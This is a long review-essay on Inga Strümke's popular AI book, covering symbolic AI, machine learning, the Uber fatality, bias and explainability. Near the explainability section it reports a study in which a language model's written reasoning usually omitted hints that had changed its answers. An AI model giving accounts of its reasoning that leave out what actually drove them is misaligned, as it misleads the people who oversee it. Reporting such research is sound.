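# Inga Strümke's "Maskiner som tenker": its account of AI and its arguments

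## The book and its account of how machines came to learn

*Maskiner som tenker* ("Machines That Think") is a popular book on artificial intelligence by the Norwegian physicist Inga Strümke. The Oslo publisher Kagge released it in April 2023. Strümke, born in Germany in 1989, has a doctorate in particle physics and works at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). She researches explainable AI, which develops methods that show why a program gave a particular output. In October 2026 she won the Akademikerprisen, a prize for research and public communication (Rognsvåg, 2026, *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen*).

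The German edition opens with a foreword by Hans Petter Dalen, a manager at IBM, and a preface in which Strümke explains how the book came about. Kagge approached her in June 2022 and planned to publish in autumn 2023. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, journalists kept calling her, and she phoned her editor from a bus to say the book had to come out in spring. SAP Press, which publishes the English edition, lists eight chapters in three parts: the history of the field, AI today, and superintelligence and "other speculation".

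Strümke says the book was Norway's best-selling non-fiction title for 17 weeks running and had sold about 60,000 copies by the end of 2023. It won that year's Brage Prize for non-fiction, according to NORLA, the agency that promotes Norwegian literature abroad. Swedish, Danish, Japanese and German editions followed, and an English one came out in January 2026. Strümke recalls that the big newspapers' reviews were all positive. In *Superkrefter til glede og besvær* (2024), a review in a medical journal, the surgeon Erik Fosse found the book easy to follow and useful well beyond the health professions. Sharp criticism is hard to find. One reader on NetGalley's *Machines That Think* (2026), a page of advance reviews, got lost in some technical passages and wanted more real-world examples, but still gave the book four stars.

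### Symbols, rules and a river

Chapter 2 starts with four young researchers who founded the field in the 1950s on the conviction that people can describe every aspect of intelligence precisely enough for a computer to simulate it. Until the mid-1990s, most researchers took this to mean that someone had to tell the computer exactly what to do, using symbols that stand for things and explicit rules for handling them. This approach is called symbolic AI. Its simplest form is a lookup table, such as a digital dictionary that pairs the German *Katze* with "cat" and always returns that translation.

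Rules go a step further than tables. Strümke's example is the General Problem Solver, a program by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, which she illustrates with an old riddle. A farmer has to get a rabbit, some carrots and a fox across a river, but his boat has room for only one of them besides him. If he leaves the rabbit alone with the carrots, it will eat them, and if he leaves the fox alone with the rabbit, the fox will eat the rabbit.

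The program needs symbols for the rabbit, the carrots, the fox, the boat and the two banks. It needs four rules: the rabbit eats carrots, the fox eats rabbits, the boat can carry any of the three in either direction, and it carries one at a time. It also needs a start state, with everything on the left bank, and a goal state, with everything on the right. Each of the four things can be on either bank, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. In six of them something gets eaten, so ten remain, and seven crossings lead from start to goal.

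| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (over) | rabbit | carrots, fox | rabbit |
| 2 (back) | nothing | carrots, fox | rabbit |
| 3 (over) | fox | carrots | rabbit, fox |
| 4 (back) | rabbit | rabbit, carrots | fox |
| 5 (over) | carrots | rabbit | carrots, fox |
| 6 (back) | nothing | rabbit | carrots, fox |
| 7 (over) | rabbit | nothing | rabbit, carrots, fox |

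The fox and the carrots can swap places in this plan. People tend to get stuck at crossing 4, since it takes the rabbit back to where it came from. Simon and Newell's program mainly compared the current state with the goal and looked for a move that reduced the difference, so a step like this is difficult for it too.

The words in the rules mean nothing to the machine. Strümke points out that the programmer could write "XY4 eats QQ5" and the solution would be the same. The programmer, who does know what the symbols mean, can easily leave something out. Strümke's own list of rules omits the condition that animals eat only when the farmer is away. A human reader assumes this condition without noticing that it is missing, but under the rules as written, the rabbit eats the carrots before the boat has moved.

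She also writes that the General Problem Solver could solve every problem with exactly defined rules, which overstates what the program could do. Chess has exact rules, but it has far too many positions for the program to solve it.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

An expert system is a program that follows rules drawn from human experts. For example, a developer interviews a car mechanic, writes down which question (such as "Does it knock when you brake?") follows which answer, and turns the result into code. In the 1960s and 1970s, many researchers expected this approach to lead to general intelligence.

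Strümke shows why it did not by writing a small one herself, in about fifteen lines of Python, that tells knock-knock jokes. The program prints "Knock, knock!", waits for the user to type something, and picks one of three names at random. It then checks the name against a chain of conditions, which give one punchline for Daisy, another for Maja, and so on. After waiting for a second reply, it prints the punchline.

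The program works if the user plays along. It never checks what the user typed, so if the user answers "go away" instead of "Who's there?", the joke continues anyway. To handle unexpected replies, which are certain to occur, the programmer would have to think of every possible reply and write a response to each by hand. The only unexpected case the code covers is an unknown joke, for which it has an apology. That apology can never appear on screen, because the program picks the name from its own list of three.

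This hardly matters with jokes, but Strümke takes a serious case from John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who warned in 1984 that expert systems lacked common sense. As she tells it, a program for drug doses recommended two weeks of a strong antibiotic for a patient with severe cholera. The drug would have killed the patient as well as the bacteria, because nobody had told the program that there is a maximum dose. In McCarthy's own essay, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the antibiotic is harmless enough, but the patient dies of cholera long before the two weeks are up because the program has no rule about treating the diarrhoea. McCarthy's version makes the better argument, because a careful developer might have spotted a missing dose limit, but adding one more rule will not fix a program that doesn't take into account that patients can die during treatment.

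Funding for AI research rose and fell with expectations. A committee appointed by the American research council in 1964 found that after more than ten years and 20 million dollars of work on machine translation, computers were still more expensive and less accurate than human translators. Funding stopped in 1966. After 1969 the Pentagon's research agency began to demand military usefulness, and money was scarce for most of the 1970s. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which spent 400 million dollars between 1982 and 1990, frightened Western governments and firms into investing again, mostly in expert systems. One brochure from those years promised "a better brain" that never fell ill or resigned. Researchers at a 1984 conference called the pattern an "AI winter". Marvin Minsky, who had lived through the first one, warned there that expectations had again grown too high. The second winter began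 three years later.

### Learning from examples

Strümke argues that people cannot write down rules for many things they do every day. For example, people recognise faces without effort, but nobody can say exactly how. This fits Moravec's paradox, named after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, which holds that what is easiest for humans and animals is often hardest to program. Machine learning avoids this problem by having the program adjust itself to data.

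In supervised learning, the data are examples with the right answer attached. SAP Press lists a section on "Flowers and Decision Trees" straight after the one on supervised learning. The most common teaching example in the field is a set of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, with the length and width of their petals recorded. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. Someone writing an expert system would ask a botanist for the questions, whereas a learning program tries every possible question on the examples and keeps the one that sorts them best.

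The program needs a numerical measure of which question is best. A common one is the chance that two flowers drawn at random from a group (putting the first back before drawing the second) belong to different species. For all 150 irises this is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. The question "Is the petal shorter than 2.45 cm?" separates all 50 *setosa* flowers from the rest. Their group scores 0, the other hundred score 0.5, and the average weighted by group size drops to 0.33. The program then repeats the process on the remaining hundred and chooses "Is the petal narrower than 1.75 cm?". This puts 49 *versicolor* and 5 *virginica* on one side, and 1 *versicolor* and 45 *virginica* on the other. Together, the two questions misclassify six of the 150 flowers. No botanist supplied either threshold, but anyone can read the finished tree and see why it put a flower where it did.

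Neural networks lack that readability. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training changes the weights to reduce the error. For example, a single unit with one weight of 0.5 and no extra function turns an input of 2 into an output of 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to the weight, here −8, which means that a larger weight lowers the error. Increasing the weight by 0.05 times the size of the slope brings it to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the squared error 1.44. Large networks repeat this for billions of weights over enormous numbers of examples. The result is a list of numbers, none of which means anything to a human reader on its own. Strümke works on this problem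 as a researcher.

Chess programs have used both approaches. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. Engineers and strong players had worked out how to judge a position and programmed those criteria into the machine. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game. It played against itself, at first at random, and after each game the training adjusted a neural network to better predict which moves were promising and who would win. In a hundred games against Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while evaluating far fewer positions per second. The same method also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi.

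AlphaZero still relied partly on symbols. Programmers wrote the rules of chess into it by hand, and it searched ahead. A finished game of chess also has an undisputed result, and the machine can play millions of games for the cost of the electricity. Most learning systems lack this advantage, since nobody can generate correctly diagnosed patients, for example, in the same way. On contests between humans and machines, ASUG, an association of SAP customers that interviewed Strümke about the English edition, quotes a line from the book: "machines defeat us because we ask them to."

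### Fluent text and understanding

The first chatbot, ELIZA, was a rule-based program. Joseph Weizenbaum built it in the mid-1960s to imitate the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. ELIZA searches each sentence for words on a list. If someone types that their mother makes good pizza, the word "mother" triggers a request to hear more about the family. If the sentence contains no listed word, the program replies with something like "What do you mean by that?"

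Weizenbaum reportedly found his secretary confiding in ELIZA. In a story from 1968, a company vice-president mistook the program for a developer, typed to it with growing irritation and finally demanded a phone call. The tendency to read understanding into text that a computer produces has since been known as the ELIZA effect. Strümke tired of ELIZA after three or four exchanges.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Given "The cat climbed up the", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, perhaps 60 per cent to "tree" and 5 per cent to "curtain". The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Nobody writes its replies in advance, as Weizenbaum did for ELIZA. It also lacks the repetitiveness that revealed ELIZA as a program, so it is much more likely to produce the ELIZA effect.

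Machine translation went the same way, but chapter 2 describes it incorrectly. Strümke presents Google Translate as a table program that is fast because it has words and their translations in one giant table. That describes a digital dictionary. Google Translate began in 2006 with phrase pairs and probabilities that software had extracted from large collections of translated documents, which is a table of sorts, but a learned one. From 2016 Google moved it to neural networks that process whole sentences. A word table could not translate properly anyway, because many words depend on context. The German *Schloss*, for example, can mean a castle or a lock, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. Storing whole sentences would not work either, since 10,000 words allow 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, there would still be 10²² to enter. The error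 matters because Strümke praises tables for their reliability, while a neural translator can produce a fluent sentence that is wrong, and a reader who trusts it like a dictionary will not check it.

Strümke told ASUG that the biggest misconception about AI is that current systems have a stable, unified understanding of the world. Coherent language, she said, "is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding". ELIZA produced coherent language without understanding, and someone who has lost their speech after a stroke can still understand what others tell them. She blames the misconception for misplaced trust. In one Norwegian example, the municipality of Tromsø proposed closing schools based on research that an AI had made up. According to Digi.no's *Inga Strümke mener folk bruker kunstig intelligens feil*, she said of that case that language models exist to write good sentences, not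 to investigate reality.

The argument removes one kind of evidence for understanding, but it does not show that understanding is absent, and other kinds of evidence have been accumulating. In July 2026 Strümke said that AI agents, programs that carry out longer tasks on their own, are far better than most master's students, as Trong-Johansen (2026) reported in *Inga Strümke*. In her prize speech that October, which the prize-giver, Akademikerne, published as *Inga Strümke*, she discussed the hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts in mathematics and physics that OpenAI had just released, and asked what follows if such models can understand something new about reality. She added that the proofs were unconfirmed and perhaps relied heavily on other people's work, as with the Navier–Stokes result on fluid flow a few weeks earlier. Credit for that result is disputed, but its proof is computer-checked,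 as Live Science (September 2026) reported in "Why would you ruin your career?". A proof that passes such a check is better evidence of understanding than good sentences are. Whether producing it counts as "understanding" depends on what the word means beyond getting hard things right, and her formula leaves that open.

### Can a reliable system contain an unreliable part?

In August 2026 Strümke debated the question in practical terms with John Markus Lervik, founder of the software company Cognite, at Arendalsuka, Norway's annual political festival. Lervik argued that a firm can build controlled systems on its own data and automate its work without the uncertainty of an open chatbot. Strümke objected that such a system is still probabilistic. Lervik disagreed, saying that the language model can direct the work while the answers come from the firm's own controlled data.

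Lasse Ruud (2026), in *Strümke har rett om språkmodellen, men overdriver*, tried to settle the matter. Ruud, who runs a company called PowerAI and is hardly neutral, writes that Strümke is right about the model but Lervik is more right about what this means for businesses. He gives the example of a user asking how much a customer named Hansen currently owes. He argues that the model should recognise the request and start a lookup in the accounting system, rather than compose an answer from memory. If the system returns 143,762 kroner, the user should see exactly that amount, even if the wording around it varies from day to day.

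This prevents invented numbers, but the model must still turn a loose question into one exact lookup, and it can get that step wrong. There may be four customers named Hansen, and "owes" may mean everything outstanding or only what is overdue. If the model picks the wrong Hansen, the accounting system will return a correct balance for the wrong person. This error is harder to catch than a made-up figure because the number matches the books. Small error rates also add up when a firm automates a chain of steps. If the model reads each step correctly 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, a chain of twenty steps comes out right about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰).

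Still, a firm needs to know how often the whole system errs on real questions and whether anyone notices in time, so "probabilistic" may be the wrong word to argue over. An operator can set a language model to choose the likeliest continuation every time, which removes the randomness but not the mistakes. McCarthy's cholera program used no randomness and would have given the same fatal advice on every run. A clerk who takes the question by telephone also mixes up Hansens now and then. Ruud's safeguards (known sources for critical data, fixed rules for important actions, a human with the last word where the stakes are high) are sensible ways to catch errors in time. Finding out how often the system errs takes measurement, and a bookkeeping lookup with one right answer is about the easiest case to measure.

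### How much of AI is still rules

Ruud's fixed rules bring back something Strümke values in the old approach. People decide exactly which rules an expert system follows, so it will not invent new ones. She also writes that most AI systems in use today are still expert systems. Her evidence is a list of examples. NASA has used expert systems for decades to monitor spacecraft, for which she cites a 1989 paper. Aircraft depend on them, hospitals and banks are full of them, and Clippy, the paperclip assistant in Microsoft Word, was one.

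Strümke's examples can't show what is true of "most" AI, and she gives no count. A count would be hard to make because people don't agree on what qualifies as AI. Nord universitet's *Viktigheten av presisjon i KI-debatten* (2026), a blog post on loose talk about AI, lists things people call AI, including spell-checkers, spam filters, chatbots and simple statistical forecasts of electricity prices. Several of these learn from data. The post also repeats the old joke that AI is whatever a computer cannot do yet. Strümke similarly notes that expert systems have become so ordinary that people now see them as "only" computer programs.

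So the claim is true if every program with hand-written if-then rules counts as AI, but then nearly all business software is AI. Under her own narrower definition, which requires the rules to come from human experts, the claim is a guess. It looks weaker still if we count uses instead of systems. Dalen's foreword says readers meet AI several times a day through Facebook, Instagram, Google searches and chatbots, all of which rely heavily on learned models. Newer systems make the count even less clear. Ruud's accounting assistant, which puts a language model in front of fixed rules, would count as both rule-based and learned.

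## Why machines make mistakes, and who answers for them

Programs make mistakes whether they follow written rules or learned weights, and Strümke opens her book with one that killed someone. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit her, and she died of her injuries. The computer was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed, but she was looking down.

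The book's prologue calls Herzberg a false negative, meaning the system failed to flag something that was there. In Strümke's telling, the car registered her but classified her as something it didn't need to stop for, like a newspaper or a plastic bag. She objects to the explanation that "the computer made a mistake", because it hides who is responsible. A computer outputs only numbers, never "person" or "plastic bag". Responsibility stays with people, because they choose the data and decide how high the number must be before the car treats an object as a person.

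An invented example shows why the threshold is hard to choose. Suppose a car meets 1,000 objects, of which 20 are pedestrians in its path and 980 are harmless. Its computer gives each object a number between 0 and 1, and the car brakes if that number reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 150 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 saves two people but causes 130 more needless stops, any of which could make the car behind run into this one. People have to decide how many such stops are acceptable, because the answer can't be calculated from the computer's numbers. They can also improve the sensors or training data, which would help the computer tell pedestrians from harmless objects and make both kinds of error rarer.

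### What went wrong in the car

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), differs from the book on what happened. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but its label for her kept changing.

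| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
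| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The label closest to Strümke's plastic bag was "unknown object". But a car has to avoid vehicles and bicycles too, so the wrong labels alone don't explain the crash. The software also failed to predict Herzberg's path as she walked across the road. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would move along the next lane, as a car or bicycle normally would.

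With 1.2 seconds left, the system predicted that she would be in the car's path, and it could no longer steer around her. This counted as an emergency, which Uber had defined mainly as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s². In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It gave the driver no warning when that second began. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently.

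After the pause, the software would use maximum braking only if that would still prevent the collision. It was too late, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles (63 km) an hour. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² without the pause would have about halved that speed, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

So the book is wrong about the mechanism. The NTSB did not find that someone had set the threshold for telling a person from a plastic bag too high. Strümke's conclusion still holds, and the real case supports it better than her version does. With the one-second pause, Uber accepted a higher risk of hitting someone to reduce needless stops. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one (Fortune, 2019).

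Even if people are responsible for a machine's mistakes, we still have to decide which people. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, not in 2019 as the book says. In July 2023, three months after the book came out, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages, and that such a crash was only a matter of time with nobody else in the car.

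The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It also called such distraction a typical effect of supervising automation, and it faulted Uber for doing too little about it. Strümke likewise writes that most people lose focus when they monitor a machine that nearly always works. The court punished the driver, but Uber faced no criminal charge, although its design relied on her to react in time.

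### When the data differ from the world

A learning program picks up whatever pattern sorts its examples, whether or not the pattern holds elsewhere. The iris classifier described earlier would label a tulip as a species of iris, because its examples include only irises. The difference between the examples and the real world is usually harder to spot.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, measured how wide the gap can be between a program's test score and its accuracy on other material. They trained a program to tell online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right 94.0 per cent of the time on unseen messages from the same collection, but only 57.3 per cent of the time on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50. The collection contained many clues that do not work elsewhere, such as message headers and authors'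 names. The researchers removed many of these and trained a second version. It scored lower on the test messages (88.6 per cent) and higher on the web pages (69.0 per cent), so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the program that did worse on the web pages.

Rare cases cause a related problem. Road footage may contain thousands of people on zebra crossings but hardly anyone pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags across a main road at night. Collecting more footage helps only slowly, because there are many kinds of rare case and each seldom appears.

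### Two meanings of bias

The book has a section on bias "for statisticians and journalists", who use the word differently. To a statistician, bias is a systematic deviation, as when bathroom scales always show two kilos too much. In public debate, it means unfair treatment of a group. Either kind can occur without the other. The scales are statistically biased but treat everyone alike. A program that correctly predicts that a firm will pay women less than men has no statistical bias, but a firm that used it to set salaries would continue the inequality.

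Strümke's main example of unfair treatment is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. It uses more than a hundred pieces of information, but not ethnicity. She reports that ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found in 2016 that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high score. ProPublica's actual finding is more serious because it concerned errors. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk.

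Leaving out ethnicity didn't help, because other information can stand in for it. Strümke writes that something similar happened in insurance, where the price gap between women and men grew after a 2015 law barred insurers from using sex to set prices. A model can predict a customer's sex fairly well from other details, such as that the customer is 18 and rides a 900 cc Yamaha.

A court could equalise the error rates by detaining white defendants who score 5 or more and Black defendants who score 7 or more, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their ethnicity, which is illegal. Strümke concludes that fairness between groups and fairness between individuals exclude each other. That is a little too strong, because there would be no conflict if the two groups reoffended equally often or if the program made no errors. Real groups and real programs rarely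 meet either condition, so in practice someone has to choose. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a program flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend and 20 per cent of those who won't. In group A it flags 40 + 10 people, so 80 per cent of the flags are correct. In group B it flags 16 + 16, so only half are correct, even though the error rates are the same in both groups.

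In 2023 Strümke still hoped that data analysis would find unequal treatment and correct it, though she thought this would be far from easy. In 2026 she told ASUG that eliminating bias is a "category error". She said that every dataset is a finite sample from a society with a history, and that every training goal contains a judgement about which errors matter more. She argued that organisations should make those choices explicit and open to audit, and document their data as carefully as the police document evidence for a trial.

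Developers can reduce bias a great deal, even if nobody can remove it altogether. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's program was wrong about 21 per cent of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test on updated versions. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen below 2 per cent, and IBM's had fallen from 35 to 17 per cent. Strümke recommends comparing results group by group, among other checks, so her practical advice fits this research better than the phrase "category error" does. With COMPAS, though, people would still have to choose between two kinds of fairness even if the data were better.

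### Huskies, wolves and snow

An audit of this kind compares a model's outputs, while explainable AI methods are used to find what produced them. The best-known demonstration of explainable AI also comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had developed a method called LIME. LIME makes many variants of one input, for example by hiding parts of a photograph, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple model to those changes and highlights the parts of the photograph that most affected the output. The simple model approximates the original model only for inputs close to that photograph.

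To test whether this helps people, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. At this point, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

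Some retellings omit or change details of the experiment. ASUG's interviewer described the flaw as an ordinary error by an AI model, without mentioning that researchers had built it in. A teaching text from the German university FAU (2025) uses the same two animals but puts the snow behind the huskies. The experiment shows that an explanation can expose a crude flaw that people might otherwise miss, but not how often real classifiers have such flaws. The students also answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some students might have thought of the snow anyway.

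### Looking for chess concepts inside a network

A highlighted area can show snow in a photograph, but highlighted squares on a chessboard cannot show whether a network that plays well has learned anything like "my queen is in danger". In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), Hammersborg and Strümke looked for such ideas in two networks that had learned by playing against themselves. They used boards of 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 squares because most research groups cannot afford to train a system like AlphaZero on the full board.

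They took their method from *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2021), which had found strong evidence of human concepts in that program. To look for the concept "in check", the researchers collect 250,000 positions in which the player is in check and 250,000 in which the player is not. They feed each position to the network and record the numbers that the units in one layer produce. On four fifths of the positions they fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts "check" or "no check" from a weighted sum of those numbers. They then test it on the remaining fifth. A probe that is right half the time does no better than guessing and scores 0. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the score is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A high score means that the layer contains the information in a simple form.

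The small-board network first learned to represent which side had more pieces, then threats to the opponent's queen, and later the chance of checkmate. It learned to play so well that almost every game ended in a draw, the correct result on that board, yet the probe detected the concept of being in check only weakly. In the larger network, the probe could detect material advantage and the chance of checkmate before training had properly begun. Hammersborg and Strümke think this is because the network's design lets information from the board pass through largely intact.

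A network that has learned nothing about chess cannot understand checkmate, even if a probe finds the concept in it, so a successful probe does not prove understanding. Hammersborg and Strümke also warn that finding a concept doesn't tell us how the network uses it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes probes of a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions. A threat to the queen is the same concept in both games, but even if a probe finds it in ordinary games, the network may still play badly in unfamiliar ones.

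Language models can explain their answers in words, but these explanations can leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Strümke still told ASUG in 2026 that we cannot interpret neural networks. Researchers can use explanations to find faults, as in the snow example, but an explanation that reveals no fault is weak evidence that the model has none.

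### What the law requires

In a passage from the book that Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, reprints, Strümke gives a more basic reason why explanations disappoint. She compares giving a simple explanation of a complicated model to drawing a cube as a square. Every explanation leaves something out, so someone has to decide what to omit.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, forces companies to make that choice. In principle, it forbids decisions made by a computer alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can demand that a human review the decision, and can contest it. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this gives people a right to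 an explanation of their own case.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the credit agency must explain to the person, in a form they can understand, which procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not. If the agency invokes trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person gets to see.

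The word "actually" makes this rule hard to meet with neural networks. A method like LIME approximates the model near one case, and the approximation can be poor. A company that gives this approximation as the reason for a refusal may be giving the customer a clear explanation that doesn't match how the model reached its decision.

### Can testing make AI safe?

Strümke told ASUG that she thinks it is "literally impossible" to test a model until it is safe, as one might try to do when nobody can fully explain it. She referred to the curse of dimensionality, which means that the number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. O'Reilly's *Curse of dimensionality* gives an example in which 10 data points are enough to cover one dimension, but three dimensions need about 1,000.

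For a self-driving car, the features include the light, the weather, the speed and what a pedestrian is carrying. If each feature has ten possible values, ten features give 10¹⁰ combinations, and a computer that runs a million tests a second can test them all in under three hours. Twenty features give 10²⁰ combinations, which would take the same computer about three million years.

That rules out testing every case, but an operator can estimate how often a system fails from a random sample. The number of tests needed is the same whether there are 10¹⁰ possible cases or 10²⁰, just as a pollster needs about as many respondents in a country of 300 million as in one of 5 million. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly drawn cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 random tests without a failure, one can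 say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand cases.

The sample does have to resemble real use. The program that sorted messages about religion passed its test with 94 per cent and then did little better than guessing on web pages. Testing for rare disasters also requires enormous samples. Strümke writes that Uber's cars had driven hundreds of thousands of kilometres before one of them killed a pedestrian, so both Uber and Vasquez had good reason to expect no trouble. That distance is too short to support her conclusion. American traffic kills about seven people per billion kilometres driven. Even a million kilometres without a death would only show that the rate was below three deaths per million kilometres, which is over 400 times the American rate. To show that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, Uber would have needed some 430 million kilometres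 without a death. Random tests also give little protection against people who look for inputs that make a model fail, which is the subject of the book's seventh chapter.

Operators can also limit where they use a system. Uber's system would start only on routes the company had mapped, and Uber did not allow tests on motorways, above 45 miles (72 km) an hour, or in heavy rain or snow. If limits like these hold ten of twenty features constant, the number of possible cases falls from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰. But the crash that killed Herzberg happened within all of Uber's limits, on a dry road with street lighting, because the company had not ruled out driving in the dark.

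After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes, and brakes hard even if that will only soften a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new version would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. Uber also made Volvo's own emergency braking available again while the computer drives. This may help more than the other changes in situations nobody has foreseen, because a separate system can sometimes stop the car when the main one has misjudged what is in front of it.

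## Work, surveillance, democracy and regulation

Uber decided how long its car would wait before braking, and people on the road bore the risk. Chapter 6 of the book discusses other decisions by a few people that affect everyone else, starting with work.

### Replacing workers or helping them

Strümke sorts the industrial revolutions by what they did to workers. In the first, looms and steam engines replaced people, and for about three generations most of them were worse off. The second, in the late 19th century, brought steel, petrol engines, electricity and telephone cables, which made workers more productive and gave them new opportunities. She groups the third, which brought electronics and computers from the late 1960s, with the second. She asks whether AI will bring a revolution that replaces workers or one that enables them.

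Strümke turns for an answer to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, author of *The Technology Trap* (2019). Frey expects AI, like the first industrial revolution, to bring prosperity in the long run but losses first for people who cannot adapt. Strümke warns that if society neglects these people, they will be angry and may vote for populists who promise to protect them. Some evidence for this comes from an earlier technology, industrial robots. In 2021 Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to these robots were more likely to support the radical right.

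Frey counts the revolutions differently from Strümke. He calls the computer age "the Great Reversal" because computers took over much of the middle-income work in offices and factories. If he is right, the kind of revolution that replaces workers returned decades before ChatGPT.

Some of Strümke's evidence that new jobs appear is good. In 1790, 90 per cent of Americans worked in farming, and in 2008 only 2 per cent did, yet the other 88 per cent are not unemployed. She also credits the World Economic Forum with the figure that 65 per cent of today's primary school pupils will have jobs that don't exist yet. The Forum did print it in 2016, but called it a "popular estimate" and credited *Shift Happens*, an online slide show by two American educators. In 2017 the BBC programme *More or Less* traced the figure back as far as a 2011 book by the scholar Cathy Davidson, but found no study behind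 it. Better evidence comes from David Autor and colleagues, who found that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But that change took 78 years, which is too slow to reassure someone who loses a job at fifty.

So far AI seems to have hurt beginners most. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, which sells AI, reported no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But they found weak evidence that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations. This pattern fits what Strümke told Trong-Johansen about agents outperforming most master's students. An employer with such an agent may keep all its staff but not advertise the junior post.

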